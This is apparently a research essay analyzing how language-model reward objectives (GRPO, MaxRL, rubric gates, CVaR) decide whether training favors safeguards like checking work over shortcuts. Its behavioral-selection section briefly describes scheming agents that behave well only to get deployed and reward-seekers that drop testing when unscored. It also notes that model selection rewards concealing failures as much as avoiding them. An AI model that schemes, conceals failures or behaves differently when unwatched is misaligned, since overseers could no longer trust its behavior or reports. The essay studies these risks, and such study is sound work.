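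A slightly different update can still penalize variation a little. *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games* (2014) describes a version that replaces the exponential with a linear approximation. Each round multiplies a share by 1 + αr, then rescales the shares to add up to one. The logarithm of this factor is roughly αr − α²r²/2, so a more variable reward does worse than a steadier one with the same average. But the penalty shrinks with the square of the step size α, while the benefit of a higher average shrinks only in proportion to α. In the valley example, the specialist loses only if α is above about 0.49, and language model training normally takes much smaller steps. With a small α, the model resembles a population of long-lived plants that survive each year and add a few seedlings, so one bad year does little damage.

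### What the plain policy gradient changes

Most language model training uses the plain policy gradient, which moves more slowly when one behavior dominates. If L is the log ratio ln(x₁/x₂), the equations in Barzdukas and colleagues give, for two behaviors and small steps,

change in L ≈ 2αx₁x₂(r₁ − r₂)

For the same difference in reward, the log-odds L between two behaviors change about 25 times more slowly when one has a 1 percent share than when each has 50 percent. The factor that causes this slowdown is always positive, so it cannot change which behavior a given round favors. It also does not change which one wins in the long run. For small steps, L + sinh L rises by α(r₁ − r₂) in each round, whatever the current shares, so the behavior with the higher arithmetic mean reward still wins.

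With three or more behaviors, however, the best one can become less common relative to a worse one for a while. Suppose a coding agent tests its edit in 5 percent of rollouts, with an average score of 1.0, and submits untested in 45 percent, with an average of 0.9. In the remaining half it gives up early and averages 0.2. Testing and submitting untested both score above the overall average of about 0.56, so training boosts both. But submitting untested is nine times as common, so it gets a much larger boost, and the ratio of testing to submitting untested falls even though testing scores higher. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients and unlimited time, every behavior below the highest average eventually disappears, but real training might stop long before that.

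The proof also covers ties. If two behaviors share the highest average reward, the one that starts out more common keeps growing relative to the other. A safeguard that gains exactly as much reward as it gives up, on average, would therefore decline relative to a shortcut that started out more common. Under multiplicative weights, the ratio between the two would stay the same.

Real training also estimates rewards from a limited number of rollouts. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the plain policy gradient, learning from one sampled action at a time with any constant learning rate, still converges with probability 1 to the action with the highest mean reward, provided that rewards are bounded and no two means are equal. In the valley example, the learner would eventually settle on the specialist even if it observed only one type's payoff per round. The proof gives little indication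 of how long this takes, and it covers a simple learner with a separate parameter for each action, unlike a language model.

When the natural policy gradient learns from samples, it can commit to a poor action so quickly that it never tries the others again. Its simple formula therefore describes training with accurate estimates of reward, and luck plays a larger role when the estimates are poor. Rad and colleagues compare this luck to genetic drift, the random change in the frequency of types in small populations. The fluctuations shrink with the square root of the number of rollouts, so they are about a quarter as large in groups of 64 as in groups of four.

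### Why mixtures disappear

Diversified bet-hedging has even less chance in ordinary reward training than the conservative kind. The training objective for a mixture of behaviors is

average reward = x₁r₁ + x₂r₂ + …

where each r is now a behavior's average reward. No mixture can score higher than its best component, so training has no reason to keep the others. Growth rates work differently. In the valley example, a lineage that produces about 17 percent specialists and 83 percent cautious plants has a geometric mean of 1.109, slightly better than the cautious type's 1.1. Reward training would instead favor 100 percent specialists.

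Two theoretical studies find that GRPO tends to concentrate on a single strategy for each prompt, but they differ on the consequences. In Rad and colleagues' equations, if the grader is reliable, the correct strategy that was most common at the start takes over, and accuracy on the prompt approaches 100 percent. Huang, Xu and Li argue that useful accuracy requires a minimum number of strategies, so concentration eventually destroys it. In their experiments, accuracy on a competition mathematics test eventually collapsed under all five standard training recipes they tried. Accuracy stayed stable when they prompted the model with several strategies during training and added a penalty if one outgrew the others. Developers can evidently preserve a mixture of strategies, but they have to add something to the training objective.

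Because training adds up rewards, whether hazards strike together also makes little difference to which behavior wins in the long run. A training step usually combines many prompts, only some of which carry a given hazard, so much of the variation averages out within the step. Some conditions, such as a broken test environment or a long series of tasks from one project, affect a whole stretch of training. These shared conditions can decide the outcome in ecology, but in reward training they mostly change how behavior develops along the way. A long run of hazard-free tasks could make testing so rare that the agent seldom tries it when the hazard returns.

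### Filtering and the choice of models

Some developers have a model attempt many tasks, fine-tune it on only the attempts that passed, and repeat. If the fine-tuned model exactly reproduces the mix of behaviors in those attempts, each round multiplies a behavior's share by its pass rate divided by the average pass rate, just as natural selection multiplies a type's share of a population by its relative fitness.

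Halving the payoffs in the valley example turns them into pass rates. A shortcut then passes every task in an ordinary round and 20 percent in a hazardous one, while a safeguard passes 55 percent in both. The shortcut's average is higher, at 60 percent, but if ordinary and hazardous rounds alternate, its share falls from half to 1.6 percent after 20 rounds, just as the specialist's did. If every round contains an even mix of ordinary and hazardous tasks, the shortcut passes 60 percent in each round and its share rises to 85 percent after 20. The grain of the training tasks therefore matters as much in filtering as it does in the valley.

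Gentler fine-tuning moves the model only part of the way toward the surviving attempts in each round, so the outcome depends on how the rounds are weighted. If they are weighted equally and the steps are small, the model settles near 17 percent shortcuts, the same mixture that suits the plants. Such training in effect maximizes the average logarithm of the pass rate. If rounds with more surviving attempts get more weight, hazardous rounds count for less and the shortcut comes to dominate.

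Developers also choose among whole models, comparing saved versions from a training run, known as checkpoints, and building later models from the ones they keep. Suppose a developer drops any candidate at its first visible disaster. If a risky candidate has a 5 percent chance of a disaster at each review and a careful one has a 0.1 percent chance, the risky candidate has a 36 percent chance of getting through 20 reviews and the careful one has a 98 percent chance. Once the developer drops a candidate, its higher average score on ordinary tasks no longer helps it.

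Developers' selection between models is probably the strongest counterpart to bet-hedging in current practice, but it is crude. A developer makes far fewer choices between models than a training run makes updates, so small differences in reliability may never affect which model is chosen. Selection also penalizes only the disasters that someone notices, so a model that conceals its failures gains the same advantage as one that avoids them.

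### Rewards that compound within a task

Some reinforcement learning problems involve compounding before the algorithm makes an update. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a betting game. An agent starts with 100 units and chooses what fraction to stake on each toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50 percent of the stake and tails takes away 40 percent. Staking everything raises expected wealth by 5 percent per toss, so it maximizes expected return. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. After 100 tosses, the expected wealth is about 13,000 units and the typical wealth is about half a unit.

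The game is non-ergodic, meaning the average over many runs at one time differs from the average over time within a single run. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) introduced this version of the game to reinforcement learning. Baumann and colleagues report that agents trained on it with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, lost less than they would have by staking everything, but still ended with less than they started with. Staking a quarter of their wealth on each toss would give the highest long-run growth, about 0.6 percent per toss.

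Researchers have proposed three ways to make training favor long-run growth. One is to transform the accumulated reward, for example by taking its logarithm in a purely multiplicative game, and then train on the changes in the transformed value. *Beyond expected value* (2025) adds the long-run growth rate to the usual objective, with an adjustable weight. A third approach makes the agent face the same choice repeatedly within each training episode, so that the consequences accumulate before it learns from them. All three help in the coin game, but Baumann and colleagues note that researchers have applied them only to relatively simple environments.

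Their other example, a delivery robot, involves a different problem. A direct route earns an average of 89 points per trip but has a 1 percent chance of destroying the robot each time, while a safe route earns 80. The direct route looks better if each trip is scored separately. But if the score covers 23 or more trips, the safe route has the higher expected total, because a destroyed robot earns nothing afterward. The safe route is therefore insurance, since an ordinary objective would favor it if the training episodes were long enough.

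Coding agents are usually closer to the robot than to the gambler. They don't carry wealth from one reward to the next, but an early mistake can ruin the rest of the task. If a task has 50 steps and each succeeds 98 percent of the time, only 36 percent of rollouts succeed. A check that raised the success rate per step to 99.5 percent would raise this to 78 percent. Ordinary expected reward favors such a check unless running it lowers reward a great deal, so training doesn't need a separate penalty for variation. An agent that trades, or that manages a budget it can reinvest, could face the gambler's problem.

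### The behavioral selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) proposed a broader account of selection inside AI systems, the behavioral selection model, and Barzdukas and colleagues describe their own experiments as a special case of it. Its basic unit is the "cognitive pattern," a computation inside an AI system that influences the system's actions. Mallen and Shlegeris predict which patterns will last by tracing how a pattern's actions affect test results, rewards and other consequences, and how these in turn affect the pattern's later influence. A pattern gains influence if training or developers select it because of the behavior it produces.

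Agents that work very differently can earn the same reward in training. One might pursue reward itself. Another might pursue some long-term goal and behave well to get deployed, which the account calls scheming. A third might have a patchwork of narrow habits and no overall goal. A coding agent of any of these kinds would run its two-minute test if testing raised the score. After training, the agent with narrow habits might keep testing where tests are useless, while the one that pursued reward might stop once it was clear that nobody was scoring it.

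The behavioral selection model does not specify how to average payoffs that vary, so it is compatible with either mean. It also includes selection outside reward training. Developers test a trained model and sometimes reject it and train again, so the pattern with the highest training reward may not reach users. Pretraining also makes some patterns more likely from the start.

According to a later clarification, the account leaves out reflection and deliberation, which could be the main influence on what AI systems pursue. Something like cultural evolution is also likely, according to the clarification, once systems have better memory and communicate more with one another. If many copies of a model read, rewrite and pass on the same notes, useful notes could spread by copying. That would be closer to multiplication than a policy-gradient update is, and a habit recorded in the notes could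 face something more like natural selection.

### The dispute over the evolution analogy

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that people should not use evolution to predict the results of AI training at all. It disputes the prediction that AI capabilities will suddenly jump ahead of the methods that keep them safe, as human capabilities jumped ahead of anything evolution had built directly. An animal's brain may go through billions of learning steps in a lifetime, but nearly all of that learning disappears when the animal dies, and selection changes the next generation's genes only slightly. Human culture let people pass on what they had learned, which produced the jump in human capabilities. AI developers train one large model directly, rather than discarding a learner after each update to some outer process, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar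 jump from the same cause.

Pope adds the general rule that if we understand the mechanism behind an evolutionary outcome and know that AI development lacks it, evolution provides no information about that outcome in AI, even as an illustration. This is a good reason to distrust loose analogies, including the claim that reward training must favor caution because evolution often does. But the rule allows comparisons where the mechanism is the same. The replicator-like equations for reward training are derived from the training algorithms themselves, so they don't depend on evolutionary theory. They also show that the comparison fails for ordinary policy-gradient updates, which do not multiply shares by payoffs.

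Another response is to compare training with selective breeding instead of natural selection. Dog breeders choose their animals' living conditions and which traits to favor, much as developers choose the tasks and the graders. The comparison is imperfect, because breeders must wait for useful variation to appear by chance, while gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters in response to each batch of examples. But it emphasizes the developer's choices. If the training tasks never contain a hazard, the model gets no reward for guarding against it, just as a breeder cannot select for herding in dogs that never meet sheep.

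## How combining rewards changes which behavior wins

Ordinary reward training favors the behavior with the higher arithmetic mean reward. Before taking that mean, a developer has to decide how to combine scores from different rollouts, prompts and criteria, and this choice can determine whether training favors a given safeguard.

### One formula for several algorithms

When each rollout simply passes or fails, several common algorithms maximize the same kind of quantity, as Davis and Recht showed:

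objective = average over prompts of h(p)

Here h is an increasing function of the pass rate p, and its form depends on the algorithm. The slope of h at the current pass rate is the weight that training gives to improving performance on that prompt. The last two rows of this table use k = 4.

| Training rule | h(p) | Slope | Slope at p = 0.30 | Slope at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward (REINFORCE) | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
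| Rejection sampling, MaxRL | ln p | 1/p | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 2.2 | 10 |
| At least one of k attempts correct (pass@k) | 1 − (1 − p)^k | k(1 − p)^(k−1) | 1.4 | 0.000004 |
| All k attempts correct | p^k | k·p^(k−1) | 0.11 | 3.9 |

These differences come from small details of how an algorithm scales its updates. Rejection sampling fine-tunes a model on only its correct answers. If each prompt's update is an average over its correct answers, a prompt with 3 correct answers counts as much as one with 30, and h is close to ln p. If the developer pools the correct answers from all prompts, easy prompts count for more because they supply more correct answers, and h is p again. GRPO's arcsine comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation.

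*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced MaxRL, which divides each prompt's update by the number of successful rollouts instead of the number of attempts. It also proves that

slope of ln p = slope of pass@1 + ½ · slope of pass@2 + ⅓ · slope of pass@3 + …

Expected reward is only the first term of this series. With N rollouts per prompt, the practical version of MaxRL maximizes the first N − 1 terms, so adding rollouts changes its objective as well as reducing noise.

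The average of ln p is the logarithm of the geometric mean of pass rates across prompts, not across time. Unlike a bad year in the valley, a failed prompt doesn't reduce the results on other prompts. The logarithm gives extra weight to prompts with low pass rates, so it penalizes uneven pass rates across kinds of prompt, even if the mix of prompts never changes.

### A specialist against a careful policy

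A policy is a model's way of responding. Suppose 5 percent of training prompts carry a hazard. A specialist policy passes 99 percent of the time on common prompts and 30 percent on hazard prompts, while a careful policy passes 95 percent of the time on both. The careful policy would win if the share of prompts carrying a hazard were above the figure in the last column.

| Training rule | Specialist | Careful | Favored policy | Hazard share needed for caution |
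|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.9555 | 0.9500 | Specialist | 5.8% |
| ln p | −0.070 | −0.051 | Careful | 3.5% |
| GRPO, large groups | 2.85 | 2.69 | Specialist | 14% |
| At least one of four correct | 0.988 | 0.99999 | Careful | 0.003% |
| All four correct | 0.913 | 0.815 | Specialist | 15% |

The logarithm favors the careful policy because it is concave, so a fall from 95 to 30 percent on a few prompts lowers the overall score more than a rise from 95 to 99 percent on many prompts raises it. The arcsine curve is concave only below 50 percent. Above that it is convex, so each extra point adds more as the pass rate approaches 100 percent, and the specialist's four extra points on common prompts raise its score considerably.

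Mroueh observes that once the pass rate exceeds one half, GRPO penalizes a failure more than it reinforces a success. The size of the penalty depends on how unusual failure is on that prompt, so this asymmetry doesn't necessarily favor caution. The specialist's advantage is −9.95 when it fails on a common prompt, but only −0.65 when it fails on a hazard prompt, where it usually fails.

The GRPO figures assume very large groups. With smaller groups, easy prompts have less effect, because often every rollout passes and the group produces no update. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculated that groups of eight produce 54 percent of the large-group update at a pass rate of 5 percent, and the formula gives the same figure at 95 percent. Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups gives the specialist 2.00 and the careful policy 1.97 in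 groups of eight. The specialist still wins, but the careful policy now needs hazards on only about 7 percent of prompts to win.

As a training objective, pass@k strongly favors the careful policy here, but it gives almost no weight to raising a pass rate from 95 to 99 percent, because four attempts at 95 percent include a success nearly every time. Training on pass@k would therefore give very little reward to a safeguard that removes occasional failures from common prompts.

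*Beyond pass@1* (2026) includes success on every attempt in a framework for measuring agents' reliability. For a given average pass rate, requiring every attempt to succeed favors policies whose failures are concentrated on a few prompts, because the chance of passing all k attempts, p^k, is a convex function of the chance p of passing one. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) found such concentration when it ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed 58.31 percent of single attempts and passed all 20 attempts on 46.89 percent of tasks. If it had the same 58.31 percent chance on every task, it would pass all 20 on about 0.002 percent of them.

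A concave h can also preserve a mixture of behaviors, which expected reward never favors. Suppose the model cannot tell hazard prompts from common ones but can vary its approach between rollouts. Under ln p, it does best by using the specialist's approach in about 20 percent of rollouts and the careful approach in the rest. This mixture scores −0.0507, slightly better than the −0.0513 for always being careful. This resembles diversified bet-hedging, with kinds of prompt in place of kinds of year.

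Davis and Recht point out that if one model can do best on every prompt, every increasing h has the same optimum, so the choice of h doesn't matter. In the example, a model that recognized hazards might pass 99 percent of the time on common prompts and 95 percent on hazard prompts, and all five rules would favor it over both of the other policies. The choice of h matters when the model cannot recognize the hazard, lacks the capacity to do well on both kinds of prompt, or is not trained for long enough. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any h to p itself.

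### Experiments with other objectives

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compared MaxRL with GRPO and with RLOO, which subtracts a baseline but does not divide by the standard deviation. In one experiment, a small model learned to find paths through a million generated mazes. MaxRL with 4 rollouts per maze did better than RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128. In another, a 360-million-parameter language model trained on the same grade-school math problems for up to 50 passes. GRPO and RLOO reached their best accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL learned more slowly, but it overtook them at about 30 passes and ended with higher accuracy.

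The largest runs trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 math problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's single-attempt accuracy on four tests. When a perfect checker could pick out a correct answer, it matched GRPO with 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples. More relevant to the specialist is how pass rates were distributed across prompts. GRPO and RLOO pushed them toward either 0 or 100 percent, while MaxRL kept a broad spread.

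Other experiments have found smaller or opposite effects. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model with four variants of GRPO, including MaxRL. After 80 steps, the variants' average accuracies ranged from 49.7 to 53.7 percent, and two runs of the same variant could differ by 1.8 points. In *Beyond the Mean*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained the same two Qwen3 base models on a smaller set of problems. On the larger model, MaxRL averaged 43.5 percent over five tests, below GRPO's 45.0 percent.

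Zhang and colleagues proposed a different objective, multi-moment policy optimization. If f is the failure rate on a prompt, it minimizes the average of

f + f² + f³ + … + f^T

Apart from a constant, this is the expected number of attempts until the first success, with counting stopped at T + 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any T above 1, if two sets of failure rates have the same mean, this objective favors the more even set. With T = 4, the specialist in the example needs 1.10 attempts on average and the careful policy needs 1.05, so the objective favors the careful policy.

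In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the method averaged 47.6 percent on the larger model and spread success more evenly across problems than GRPO did. Raising T above 4 made the results much worse. They attribute this to noise, since a group of eight rollouts gives a poor estimate of a high power of the failure rate.

These experiments measured success at mathematics and mazes and did not record checking or caution. They show that the choice of objective can change how evenly a model succeeds across prompts. Training would favor a safeguard through this effect only if the safeguard raised the pass rate on prompts where the model otherwise did badly.

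### Counting wins and ignoring their size

Dividing by the standard deviation has another effect when scores can take more than two values. Suppose checking always lowers the score by 0.02, perhaps because the developer deducts for time. Checking prevents a loss of 1 on the 5 percent of prompts that contain a hazard, and half the rollouts in each group check.

| | Common prompts (95%) | Hazard prompts (5%) | Average |
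|---|---|---|---|
| Reward with checking | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Reward without checking | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Advantage of checking, group mean subtracted | −0.01 | +0.49 | +0.015 |
| Advantage of checking, also divided by standard deviation | −1 | +1 | −0.90 |

Checking earns more on average, but GRPO trains the model to stop checking. Each group contains only two different scores, so its standard deviation is half the gap between them. Dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1 whether the gap is 0.02 or 0.98. The result therefore depends on how often checking scores higher, regardless of the margin. Without the division, training favors checking if more than 2 percent of prompts carry the hazard, but with it the threshold is 50 percent.

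This reversal is derived from GRPO's formula, not from an experiment. It does not require exactly half the rollouts to check, only that each group contain some that check and some that do not. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) proved the simplest case, that in a group of two the advantage depends only on which rollout scored higher.

Other sources of variation weaken the effect. Suppose 20 percent of rollouts fail for reasons unrelated to checking. In a large group, these failures make the standard deviation about 0.4 on common prompts, so the 0.02 penalty for checking stays small after the division, and training favors checking again. But in groups of eight, about 17 percent of groups on common prompts happen to contain no such failure. In those groups the penalty is the only difference between rollouts, and normalization magnifies it enough for checking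 to lose overall. The reversal is therefore most likely with small groups and tasks the model already does well.

Training runs with fractional rewards have shown the same magnification. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained language models to recommend lists of items and scored each item by how many people had named it. If one list in a group included an item that only 1 of 40 people had named, and the other lists included no item that anyone had named, that list received the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. One run on a three-billion-parameter model diverged after about 850 steps. A run on another model, with list length also controlled, trained normally. The paper describes the magnification as a worst case. Dividing by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch avoided the problem. In the checking example, this would preserve the ordering by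 average reward, because every group would have the same divisor.

A simpler remedy is to stop dividing, as in Dr. GRPO, a variant that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced. Bay and Yearick found that removing the division restores h(p) = p for pass-or-fail scores. Using solve rates from 215,608 mathematics problems, they calculated that very easy and very hard problems contribute 24.7 percent of the total update with the division, compared with 13.9 percent without it.

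Omitting the division can cause trouble when a developer adds several rewards together. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required output format. Over five runs, the averages on a tool-calling test were:

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
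| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

GDPO normalizes each reward separately within the group, then adds the results. In a group of two rollouts where one satisfies neither reward, the other therefore gets twice the advantage for satisfying both rewards as for satisfying only one. Under GRPO, it gets the same advantage in either case.

Even with separate normalization, checking wins only if the cost term has a small enough weight. The cost term alone would give checking an advantage of −1 on every prompt, while the correctness term would give it +1 on only 5 percent of prompts. The weights matter more than before because normalization erases the original size of the cost. If the developer multiplies the normalized cost by 0.02, the average advantage of checking is 0.05 − 0.02 = +0.03. With any weight above 0.05, checking loses. This too is an inference from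 the formula, since Liu and colleagues did not include a cost for checking.

### Sums, products and gates

Many tasks have no single correct answer, so developers give a judge model a rubric, meaning a list of criteria, and combine the results. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to score each criterion separately and take a weighted sum. Suppose a rubric for a coding agent covers fixing the reported issue, keeping other features working and writing clear code. Two patches might score as follows:

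| | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Issue fixed | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Other features still work | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Clear code | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Average, or zero if other features score below 0.5 | 0 | 0.70 |

With the average, A can make up for breaking other features by doing well elsewhere. Products and minimums make this harder, and the gate in the last row prevents it for one chosen criterion.

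A gate, which reduces the whole score to zero when a requirement fails, can determine whether training favors a safeguard. Suppose an agent that never checks its work breaks other features in 5 percent of rollouts and otherwise earns full marks, while checking lowers its score elsewhere by 0.02. If working features carry 20 percent of a weighted sum, breaking them lowers the average score by 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, so the agent scores higher without checking. With a gate, breaking them lowers the average by 0.05, so the agent scores higher by checking. The gate turns checking into insurance by enlarging the loss that checking prevents. This is not bet-hedging, even when the gate works by multiplying scores, because training still takes the arithmetic average of the gated scores.

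Recent methods for language models use several versions of this idea:

- *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how a model can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. It groups criteria that must all hold and scores each group as one item.
- *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them.
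- *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary score by a 0 or 1 for each rule against exploiting the grader, so breaking one rule removes the whole reward.
- *Focal Reward* (2026) keeps the sum but shifts weight away from criteria that the model already satisfies. With fixed weights, easy criteria such as fluency tend to fill up early while harder ones lag.

*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) compared two ways of using the same rubric judgments, with everything else held fixed. One version used them only as a gate, to accept or reject groups of rollouts, and the other added them to the reward. The gated version did better at revising paragraphs and answering medical questions. With the combined reward, the model stopped revising the paragraphs at all. The gate had little effect on a third task, about contracts, where the required output format made it hard to write a thorough rubric.

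Giving one reward only when another goal is met may work better than changing the rewards' weights. When Liu and colleagues rewarded both correct and short answers, training favored the easier goal, and halving the weight on length barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit. Under GDPO, giving the length reward only for correct answers raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a competition test from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, although the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent.

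Gates also discard information. If every rollout in a group fails the gate, they all score zero, so the model learns nothing about which came closest to passing. A weighted sum would still distinguish them. If the model rarely avoids a hazard, training with a gate on it may therefore need to start with easier examples or give partial credit.

### Protecting the worst group

A developer can also take the minimum across kinds of prompt, using a worst-group objective that scores a policy by its results on the kind where it does worst. Under this objective, the specialist in the earlier example scores 0.30 and the careful policy scores 0.95, no matter how rare the hazard prompts are.

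Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, used a softer version, which works as follows:

1. Estimate how often the model solves each prompt at least once in eight attempts.
2. Sort the prompts into groups by this estimate, in steps of ten percentage points.
3. Keep a running average of the loss in each group, so that a group does not gain weight merely by being large.
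4. Multiply the advantages on each prompt by its group's weight, which is higher for groups with higher recent losses.

Training with the method instead of GRPO raised the share of mathematics problems solved within eight attempts by a relative 9.7, 13.1 and 9.0 percent for Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, respectively.

Whether such a method protects a safeguard depends on how the developer groups prompts. The specialist passes only 30 percent of single attempts on hazard prompts, but it solves about 94 percent of these prompts within eight attempts. Panaganti and colleagues' procedure would therefore usually put hazard prompts in the same top group as the common prompts and give them no extra weight. Grouping prompts by hazard would avoid this, but the developer would have to know which prompts contained a hazard.

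### Good and bad tails

Tail-risk objectives focus on the worst outcomes without sorting prompts into groups. The standard measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst α percent of rewards. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Chaudhary and colleagues that added CVaR to preference training to make a model avoid very low-scoring responses.

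CVaR can favor a safeguard that lowers the average reward. Suppose the hazard in the checking example affects only 1 percent of prompts. Checking then lowers the average reward from 0.99 to 0.98, but it raises the average of the worst 5 percent of rewards from 0.80 to 0.98, so CVaR over that 5 percent favors checking. CVaR is closer to conservative bet-hedging than gates are, because it accepts a lower average to avoid bad outcomes.

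CVaR does not protect the careful policy if the developer applies it to pass-or-fail scores pooled over all prompts. The specialist from the earlier example fails 4.45 percent of rollouts overall, and the careful policy fails 5 percent. Among the worst 5 percent of rollouts, the specialist's average score is 0.11 and the careful policy's is zero, so CVaR favors the specialist, just as the ordinary mean does. To protect the careful policy, the developer would have to use graded losses or apply CVaR to each prompt's pass rate.

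Rare failures are also hard to train on. If one rollout in a thousand goes badly wrong, a group of eight contains such a rollout less than 1 percent of the time, however heavily the objective weights the failure. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that ordinary sampling can provide very little signal about low-reward outputs, so it trains a second sampler to find them.

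Some tail objectives encourage risk instead. *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), which studies flow models rather than language models, uses the lower tail to avoid failures and the upper tail to search for exceptional results. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) introduces TailRL, an upper-tail method for language models. TailRL maximizes the log-probability that the reward exceeds a threshold, averaged over all thresholds, which gives extra weight to rare high rewards.

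In one test, a 1.7-billion-parameter model rewrote slow programs. An incorrect program scored zero and a correct one scored its speedup, so copying the original scored a safe 1. Before training, 74.4 percent of rewrites were incorrect and only 2.1 percent were correct and faster. When trained with GRPO or RLOO, the model soon learned to copy the original, with more than 98 percent of programs correct and an average reward just below 1. When trained with TailRL, it produced more incorrect programs but reached an average reward of 2.92.

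Copying was thus the cautious choice, and it did not maximize average reward. Training with GRPO and RLOO led to copying because it was common and reliable early on, while the better rewrites were rare. The logarithm in TailRL weakened caution, whereas the one in MaxRL would favor the careful policy over the specialist. The effects differ because the logarithm applies to a low chance of passing a hazard prompt in MaxRL and to a low chance of an exceptional result in TailRL.

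## Which features of the training tasks make a safeguard pay

However a developer combines rewards, the tasks themselves determine how often a check prevents a failure and how much score the failure would have lost. Under plain expected reward, a check pays if

h · c · L > k + (1 − h) · f · a

Here h is the hazard rate, the share of tasks on which the agent's work would fail without the check. The catch rate c is the share of those failures that the check finds and the agent then repairs. L is the score that a failure loses, and k is the premium. In the last term, which covers false alarms, f is the chance that the check flags sound work, and a is the average score lost when it does, perhaps because the agent tries to fix something that already worked.

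Suppose a failure loses 1 point, the check catches 80 percent of failures, the premium is 0.02 and there are no false alarms. The check breaks even when 0.8h = 0.02, which is a hazard rate of 2.5 percent. Changing one term at a time moves the threshold a long way:

| Change to the example | Hazard rate needed |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Catch rate of 40% | 5% |
| Premium of 0.002 | 0.25% |
| Failure loses 0.2 | 12.5% |
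| Failure loses 10 | 0.25% |
| False alarms on 5% of sound work, each losing 0.2 | 3.7% |

### Rare hazards

A training step might use 512 prompts. If 1 prompt in 1,000 carries a hazard, a batch contains about 0.5 hazard prompts on average, and 60 percent of batches contain none. A hazard prompt provides evidence about checking only if the agent checks in some of its rollouts and not in others. If the agent checks in 5 percent of rollouts, a group of eight includes at least one check 34 percent of the time. A group that shows the benefit of checking therefore turns up about once every six steps, while each step contains about 172 groups that show the premium.

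This imbalance makes the estimate of the check's benefit far noisier than the estimate of its premium, though it does not bias the average update, because the rule weights each outcome by its frequency. If a failure lost 100 points instead of 1, the check would save 0.08 points per task on average, four times its premium, but most steps would still contain only evidence against it. If a run of such steps cut checking to 1 percent of rollouts, a group would reveal the benefit only about once every 25 steps.

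A hazard this rare justifies the check only if the loss exceeds 25 points, so a loss of 1 point is too small. A developer can avoid both problems by including the hazard in more tasks. If 1 prompt in 20 contained it, a batch would have about 26 hazard prompts, and the check would be worthwhile even with a loss of 1 point.

### Losses that the score leaves out

Many training runs score each rollout 0 or 1, so deleting a database loses no more reward than getting a digit wrong. If the deletion does 500 times as much harm as the wrong digit, the check is worthwhile for the user at any hazard rate above 0.005 percent, but the threshold in training is still 2.5 percent. Between those rates, training discourages a check that the user would want. A developer could score the deletion at −50, but in a group with only two different scores, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel the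 effect of the larger penalty.

On hard tasks the recorded loss can be well below 1. If an agent with sound work so far would still pass only 30 percent of the time, repairing a fault gains 0.3 points on average. The threshold then rises to 8.3 percent if the developer subtracts the premium from every score. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) instead multiplies the final score by a discount for each check. A failed attempt scores zero with or without the discount, so a discount of 0.98 keeps the threshold at about 2.5 percent on both easy and hard tasks.

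Grader errors also shrink the recorded loss. Suppose a grader accepts 90 percent of correct work and 30 percent of faulty work. A fault then lowers the average score by 0.6, and the threshold rises to 4.2 percent. But if the premium arises because more tasks fail for lack of time, grader errors shrink the premium in the same proportion as the loss, and the threshold doesn't change.

A set of tests can catch most faults and still miss the ones a safeguard is meant to prevent. For example, the tests might reject 95 percent of faulty patches but not cover the login page. Edits that break the login page then lose no reward, so training gives no reason to check for them, however common they are. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found something similar with weak tests for programs. Training on them did not make wrong answers more common overall, but close to half of the mistaken reward went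 to real bugs, concentrated on tasks that developers could have identified in advance.

### Errors that graders repeat

A training step adds up contributions from hundreds of prompts, so the effect of grading errors depends on whether they push the model in a common direction. If B errors each have size s, and ρ is their average alignment (0 if their directions are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the size of their sum is

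s · √(B(1 + (B − 1)ρ))

For 512 errors of size 1, this comes to about 23 if ρ is 0 and 512 if ρ is 1. Correct grades share a direction across prompts, so in a large batch their combined effect becomes larger than that of unrelated errors.
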